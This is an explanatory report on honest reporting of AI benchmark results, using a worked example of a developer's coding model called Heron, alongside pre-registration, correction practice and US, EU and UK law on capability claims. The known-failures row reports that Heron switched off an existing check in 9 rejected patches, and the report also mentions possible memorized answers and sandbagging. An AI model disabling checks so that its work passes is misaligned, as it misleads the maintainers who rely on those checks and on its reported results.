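| Test and audit | MendBench has 500 public tasks. Outside auditors labeled 40 of them faulty, and the main result leaves those out. Heron passed 34 of the 40, including 19 of the 25 with overly strict tests, so it may have memorized some answers. |
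| Setup | The version that customers get, in Larkfield's standard harness, at high reasoning effort and without web access. Five runs at about $2 per attempt. Larkfield chose among four versions of Heron using other tasks. A linked file has the prompts, the code and the result of every task. |
| Result | 80.0% of 460 tasks, averaged over five runs (95% range: 75% to 85%). On all 500 tasks the average was 80.4%, and single runs ranged from 79.2% to 82.0%. |
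| Comparison | Larkfield ran Osprey on the same tasks in the same harness. In the first run of each, Heron scored 80.0% and Osprey 78.5%. The 95% range for the gap is about −2 to 5 points, which doesn't establish a lead. Larkfield also ran two other coding benchmarks, and Osprey leads on one of them. |
| Real work | 120 bug reports from 12 private projects. Maintainers didn't know who had written each patch. They accepted 66 of Heron's (55%, range 43% to 67%) and 84 by human programmers (70%). Larkfield had set a target of 60% for Heron and missed it. |
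| Known failures | Heron solved only 41% of the tasks that required changes to more than three files. In 9 of its 54 rejected patches, it had switched off an existing check. |
| Who ran it | Larkfield ran the benchmarks. A testing company ran the trial for a fixed fee, and Larkfield could not edit its findings. |
| Withheld | The private code, because it belongs to the 12 projects. Auditors can see it if they sign a confidentiality agreement. |

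Heron did score 82%, but that was the best of its five runs. It solved 402, 410, 399, 403 and 396 of the 500 tasks, an average of 402, or 80.4%. Removing the 40 faulty tasks, along with Heron's 34 passes on them, leaves 368 passes on 460 tasks, or 80.0%.

The error range allows for similar results on tasks from the same project, since the 460 tasks come from 46 projects with ten tasks each. If results within a project have a correlation of 0.1, the standard error rises from 1.9 to 2.6 percentage points, which gives the range of 75% to 85%. This range is slightly wider than necessary because averaging five runs removes some of the random variation between runs.

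The report should drop the phrase "the best ever" because the gap between Heron and Osprey could easily be due to chance. Heron solved 31 tasks that Osprey didn't, and Osprey solved 24 that Heron didn't. Two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about 40% of the time.

The new headline could be "Heron fixes 80% of bugs in a coding test, level with its top rival, and 55% in a trial on private code". A company that wants help with its own software learns much more from this than from the old headline, which would have led it to expect about four usable patches out of five. The trial suggests slightly more than one in two. Larkfield's marketing staff will like the new headline less, especially if Osprey's developer keeps advertising its own best run.

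Larkfield's page covers the minimum set out in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from Canada's industry department, ISED. The guide asks evaluators to disclose the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, the limits of the result, and any conflicts of interest. Larkfield also includes the trial and the known failures because a buyer needs them most.

### What a standard format costs

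Larkfield's page is short enough to read, but it leaves out details needed to repeat the test. Those are in the linked file, which few people will open. Evaluation Cards addresses this problem by showing the same record in two ways. Researchers see which settings are missing, while other readers see a sentence such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." The people Reuel and colleagues interviewed mostly liked this, and one called the time it saved "huge". But the researchers interviewed only about a dozen people, recruited through their own networks, so we don't yet know whether such records help people make better decisions. In the meantime, a sensible rule is to put anything that would change the headline on the page. The best-of-five selection therefore has to go there, while the exact temperature can stay in the file.

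A common format makes models easier to compare, but a developer can fill in every box for a bad test. Under the rules of the June audit, two numbers were enough for most results to count as reproducible. Reuel and colleagues warn of "safetywashing", in which developers present complete paperwork as proof of a good evaluation. Partly for this reason, they give no grades. But each model's page has a badge with a percentage, such as "36%" for Claude Opus 4.7, which many people will read as a grade, and the project's guide for developers explains how to raise that percentage.

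Forms that cover only test settings also don't show how developers chose their tests. *PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues) points out that the largest developers say very little in recent system cards about why they include particular benchmarks, or whether they ran others and left them out. A standard report should therefore require the developer to list every relevant test it ran. A dishonest developer could still leave some out, but that would be a false statement, which is riskier than staying silent. Outsiders could also check a few reports in detail each year, so that a developer couldn't assume its report would go unchecked.

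The report's format has to stay the same while the tests change. MendBench will eventually become too easy, or its answers will leak, and Larkfield will need another test. It can keep the report's ten parts and run both the old and the new test on Heron and one older model. Readers can then see how much of any change in scores comes from the test. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (a group of government AI institutes), recommends always scoring models' answers in the same way, but allows prompts and settings to differ if the aim is to find out the best that each model can do.

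Small developers can't afford everything in Larkfield's report. Reporting the settings costs almost nothing, since testing software already records them and Every Eval Ever can convert the records from several common tools. Audits and trials with expert graders are much more expensive. ISED says that disclosure should be proportionate to a system's potential impact and risk, which seems right. A small developer could run MendBench once for about $1,000 instead of five times for $5,000, and the error range would be only slightly wider. It could write "not done" next to the trial rather than leave it out, so that readers can tell the developer isn't hiding a bad result.

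When a developer releases its model's weights, anyone can download the exact same model and repeat the tests without asking permission. But people often compress or retrain a model after downloading it, and the published scores may not apply to the altered version, so the developer should identify the exact files it tested. If a standard required expensive evidence from every developer, some smaller ones would probably stop publishing scores, and readers would know less.

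### Deciding before the results

Larkfield could have chosen its best run, a different level of effort or a lower target after it saw the scores. A plan written beforehand prevents this, or at least makes it visible. Before the first run, the developer should fix:

- the claim, and the result that would count as success
- every benchmark that will appear in the announcement, good score or bad
- how it will choose the version of the model to test
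- the harness, the effort level, the number of runs, and whether it will report the average
- the rule for leaving out faulty tasks
- the rival models and how it will compare them
- who will grade the real work, and when the results will come out

PREP-Eval describes how to do this in six phases. In the first three, the evaluators set their goals, design the test and write a plan, which they submit to a repository that records the date. They then collect the data, analyze it and publish a report that explains every departure from the plan. The plan can stay private at first, so a developer that doesn't want its rivals to know about an unreleased model can publish the plan with the results.

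Carro and colleagues took the idea from medicine, where most countries require researchers to register a trial before it starts, and from sciences such as psychology. They say it tends to reduce false positives there. There is less evidence for AI. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023) reports interviews with people who had used such a plan in a practice exercise, and concludes that several of them might otherwise have overestimated or underestimated how well their models would do on new data. None of the 635 benchmarks in the June audit had a link to a registered plan, but this is weak evidence of how many plans exist, because the project had created the field for that link itself.

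Developers can reuse most of a plan from one model to the next, which should ease some of the concern that it slows down a launch. Carro and colleagues also report that the UK's AISI has said registering plans speeds up its work.

A developer can still cheat by running a public benchmark, seeing the score and then registering a plan to run it. Carro and colleagues think a public plan discourages this, because reviewers may ask for changes that the finished test doesn't include. It would be safer for an outside tester to keep some questions private until it receives the plan. A developer could also register several plans and mention only the one that worked out, so the repository should show how many plans each developer has registered.

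Testers can't fix every choice in advance, because they have to experiment to get a model's best performance. In its guide, the international network asks them to record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. If Larkfield experiments on practice tasks and then freezes the setup, the experiments can't inflate the final score.

### Publishing corrections

Even a careful report will sometimes contain mistakes. When OpenAI changed five figures after the launch of GPT-6 Astra, readers learned about it from *Fortune*. The Evaluation Cards project has a better policy. The EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards for Model Developers* says the project never edits old records and publishes each correction in a new, dated version. It also asks developers to keep their own documents stable and dated.

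The project could apply this more thoroughly to its own guides. The developer guide still gives the share of scores with complete setup documentation as only about 3%, which fits the June audit, while the home page's 78% implies a share of about 22%. Each figure is reasonable under its own rules, but a reader who sees both will assume that one is wrong.

A correction should state the old figure, the new figure, the date, the reason and any conclusion that changes. It should appear at the top of the original report, with a link to the old version. If the developer has only updated the model or improved the harness, it should publish a new result and leave the old one in place, because the old one was correct for the model and harness used.

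Suppose Larkfield discovers two weeks after launch that 12 of the 460 tasks had the finished repair in the project's saved history. In the first run, Heron passed all 12 and Osprey passed 3. The notice, again with invented numbers, might read:

*Version 1.1, two weeks after launch. We removed 12 tasks because models could look up the answers. In the first run, Heron's score changes from 80.0% to 79.5% and Osprey's from 78.5% to 79.9%. Osprey is now slightly ahead, but the difference is still too small to show which model is better. We are recalculating the five-run average.*

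Heron's score fell by only half a point, but the two models changed places. The claim that they are about level is still correct, but Larkfield would have had to retract "the best ever" if it had made that claim. Larkfield should also send the notice to the leaderboards and journalists that used the first figures, since most of them won't check the report again.

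## What the law asks of capability claims

Larkfield corrected its scores voluntarily. A less careful developer may need legal pressure, which comes from two kinds of law. Consumer and securities laws forbid companies from misleading customers or investors in anything they announce. Newer AI laws require the largest developers to disclose some test results, mostly about catastrophic risks. A developer can usually keep an ordinary coding score private, but it needs evidence for any score it advertises.

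### Evidence before the claim

In the United States, a company must have a reasonable basis for an objective claim about a product before making it. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this rule and explained it in a policy statement attached to a 1984 decision. If a company advertises that "tests prove" something, it needs at least the level of proof it advertises. For other claims, the amount of evidence required depends on several factors, including the harm a false claim could do, the cost of getting evidence and what experts in the field consider reasonable.

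A company that makes a claim without a reasonable basis breaks the law even if a later test shows the claim was true, although the FTC will often decide not to bring a case then. The rule also covers claims an advertisement only implies, if that interpretation is reasonable.

The FTC's *Statement of Policy Regarding Comparative Advertising* applies the same test to comparisons as to other advertising, so launch tables that include rivals must meet that test too. Claims about a product's safety features need stronger support, because the FTC's *Notice of Penalty Offenses Concerning Substantiation of Product Claims* requires scientific evidence for them.

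### The Workado case

In August 2025 the FTC settled a case with Workado over an accuracy claim. The company sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98.3% accurate on text from models such as ChatGPT and Claude.

According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Workado had neither built the underlying model nor tested it on the kind of text its customers submitted. Students in Norway had made the model for an undergraduate thesis. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, and published their test results online. Workado took its 98.3% figure from the results on academic text. On a mix of non-academic human and AI writing, the model's best accuracy was 74.5%, and it caught only 53.2% of the AI-written texts. Workado promoted the tool mainly for marketing copy and other everyday writing.

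The FTC was a little careless with these numbers itself. In its April 2025 press release, the FTC gave 53% as the tool's accuracy on general-purpose content, and Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* quotes an FTC official who called it "no better than a coin toss". But 53.2% is the share of AI-written texts that the model caught, while its best overall accuracy was 74.5%. If both figures came from one test with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the model must have been right about 96% of the human ones:

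(53.2 + 95.8) / 2 = 74.5

Such a tool would miss almost half of the AI writing but would rarely flag human writing as AI-generated. Workado's accuracy claim was still far too high, but a student worried about a false accusation would draw the wrong conclusion from the press release.

Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's *Decision and Order* contains no fine and will normally last 20 years. Under it, Workado must:

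- have competent and reliable evidence for any claim about how well its detectors work, every time it makes the claim
- keep the test data, its reasons for choosing the test and the metrics, and its explanation of why the data suit the expected uses
- keep records of any steps it took to prevent overlap between training and test data
- keep any evidence that contradicts the claim for five years after it last makes the claim
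- email its subscribers about the settlement.

Auditors could answer many of their questions about a benchmark from these records, but the public can't see them. The proposed order would have required Workado to post a description of its evidence within a day of making a claim, according to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025). The final order has no such requirement, though it still refers to a provision on a "public statement". Two advocacy groups asked the FTC to make Workado submit its detector for independent testing. The FTC declined, saying that evidence could include independent testing but the order was already adequate.

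### When the score is true

Workado had a real test result, but it used the result to sell its tool for a different kind of writing than the one tested. A developer therefore can't defend a misleading advertisement just by showing that the number in it came from a real test.

Larkfield's first headline was "82% on a leading coding benchmark, the best ever". Heron did score 82% once, so Larkfield could prove the literal claim. But a reasonable buyer might conclude that 82% was a typical result, that Heron was better than its rivals and that it would fix about four out of five bugs in the buyer's own code. Larkfield's full results supported none of these conclusions. The FTC would have a good argument that the headline was misleading, especially since Larkfield knew about the other results.

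OpenAI's launch table for GPT-6 Astra is a harder case. The ARC-AGI-3 scores in the table came from different harnesses, and the footnote didn't mention this, which could mislead a buyer about the size of the improvement. But Astra was still far ahead of the older model when both used the standard harness, so OpenAI had strong evidence for the broader claim that Astra was much better.

The Workado case is only a rough guide to how a dispute like this would end. Workado settled, so no court tested the FTC's argument. Workado's customers also had a clear use for its tool, while people use a general-purpose model for many different tasks, so the FTC would have to show what a score on one benchmark led buyers to expect.

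### Europe, Britain and investors

The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive explicitly covers claims whose overall presentation deceives consumers, even if every fact is correct. Many of an AI developer's customers are businesses, and a separate directive on misleading and comparative advertising protects them. It allows comparisons with rivals only if they concern relevant, verifiable and representative features. A developer that kept its test and settings secret would have trouble showing that a comparison was verifiable.

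The United Kingdom's advertising code, much like the American rule, requires companies to hold documentary evidence for objective claims before publishing them. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 also bans misleading commercial practices, and the competition regulator can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

US securities law protects investors by forbidding false statements about important facts and half-truths, which mislead by leaving something out. In 2024 two investment advisers paid the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) a total of $400,000 to settle charges that they had claimed to use AI in ways they did not. In April 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app. They alleged that he had told investors that AI completed more than 90% of purchases automatically, when the true share was essentially zero and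 contract workers were making the purchases.

These cases are much easier to judge than a flattering choice of benchmarks. A developer that told investors its model "leads the industry" based on one test, while hiding that it lost on five others, might be telling a half-truth. If the developer said nothing about the model's performance, it would usually be safe, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024) that silence alone doesn't violate the part of the main antifraud rule that covers misleading statements.

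### What developers must disclose

Three laws require developers to report on tests of their most advanced models.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | What it requires about tests | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | Duties began in August 2025, and fines became possible in August 2026 | For models with "systemic risk", the evaluation results, criteria, metrics and methods | Mainly the EU's AI Office; the public may get a summary |
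| California's SB 53 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement | The public; a state office also receives confidential summaries about models in internal use |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 | Almost the same as California's | The public, and a new state office |

California and EU rules differ mainly in who receives the information. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025) contrasts California's public reports with the EU's disclosures to regulators. An EU official may therefore learn much more about a test than a buyer does.

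The AI Act requires developers to document how they evaluated a model and how they looked for its limitations, so a score alone wouldn't satisfy it. The voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, has more detailed rules. Signatories send the AI Office a report on each model with systemic risk and agree to guard against under-elicitation and sandbagging. They also agree to use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified.

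California's law is less demanding. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Every developer of such a model must publish basic facts, such as its intended uses, but only those with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their risk assessments, which they can do in a system card. A number alone would not count as a summary, but the law has no rules on how detailed the summary must be or on reporting the harness, the number of attempts or the margin of error. Some of the vague safety reports from spring 2025 might well have met its requirements.

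SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. This prohibition could matter more than the reporting duty. If a developer deliberately tested its model in a bad harness and then announced that the model couldn't help build a weapon, the statement could be illegal even if the score was accurate. A developer that made an honest mistake could rely on an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

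Neither California nor New York requires an outside evaluation. A large developer has to report how far outsiders were involved, but it may report that none were. An earlier draft of California's SB 53 would have required annual outside audits of developers' compliance with their own safety protocols, but the final law does not. The audits would have started only in 2030, to give the auditing industry time to grow, according to a California State Assembly bill analysis. A separate New York bill on outside verification is still in committee, according to the legislation-tracking site Smith Moses (2026).

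New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The text from the New York State Senate lets a new office consider additional reporting or publication requirements, so the office could ask for test settings without a new law.

The state penalties are small for companies of this size. California can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is about 0.2% of revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold. New York can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

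### Proposals in Washington

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main bills on advanced AI in Congress, none of which has become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

The bills differ on who does the testing. The FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts would rely on independent verification organizations, and MONITOR would also require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use or release. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, and several generations of models could come out in that time.

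The July version of FRONTIER dealt more directly with reporting. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes requirements for model cards and independent audits that varied with the developer's size. The revised bill is Representative Lori Trahan's, and Jay Obernolte, who sponsored the July version, has not formally signed on to it.

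In the meantime, the White House is relying on promises. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that six companies signed a joint commitment in September 2026 that includes independent audits, and describes the arrangement as self-regulation. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by December 31. The audits could produce useful evidence about dangerous capabilities, but hiring an auditor doesn't commit a company to publishing the findings.

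### Contracts

Buyers can demand evidence of how well models do ordinary work, which these laws and bills mostly don't cover. In December 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies to obtain documents such as model cards from companies that sell them language models. This gives developers a commercial reason to write the documents, but a vague model card could still meet the requirement.

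A contract can be much more specific. Suppose a company wants Heron to produce patches that its maintainers accept unchanged at least 60% of the time. The contract could name the model version and harness, require a test on the company's own bug reports, and make payment depend on the result. The test would need a fairly large sample. If the true rate is near 55%, about 380 unrelated bug reports give a margin of error of 5 points, while 40 give a margin of about 15 points.

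Small companies usually have to accept a developer's standard terms. A government could help them by publishing the results of its own tests, if its contract allows this.

### Would more law help?

A law that named particular benchmarks would soon be out of date. If a legislature had required scores on SWE-bench Verified in 2024, developers would have had to keep reporting them long after OpenAI found the test contaminated. Krywko warns in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that methods for testing dangerous capabilities are also falling behind. SB 53 avoids this problem by letting developers choose their own tests and thresholds, but that also lets them choose weak ones. A better law would require developers to describe their method, whatever test they use, and let a regulator update the details.

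The computing and revenue thresholds in the reporting laws exclude most small developers. Advertising law applies to companies of every size, but the FTC considers the cost of evidence. Workado could have avoided its mistake without paying for a test, because the less flattering results were already public.

Some critics think these laws require too little. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) calls SB 53 a foundational but limited regime and questions whether disclosure is an adequate response to catastrophic risk. A published warning doesn't stop a developer from releasing a model, which is why the bills in Congress would let the government block a release. The objection is weaker for ordinary capability claims, because buyers can act on a bad result themselves.

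Stricter rules could also encourage developers to say less. If Larkfield replaced "80.0% of 460 tasks" with "our most capable model yet", the FTC would have much less to challenge and buyers would have almost nothing to check. Regulators can limit this effect by taking action against companies that hide contrary results, but not against those that publish an honest score, with its settings and margin of error, that later turns out to be wrong.
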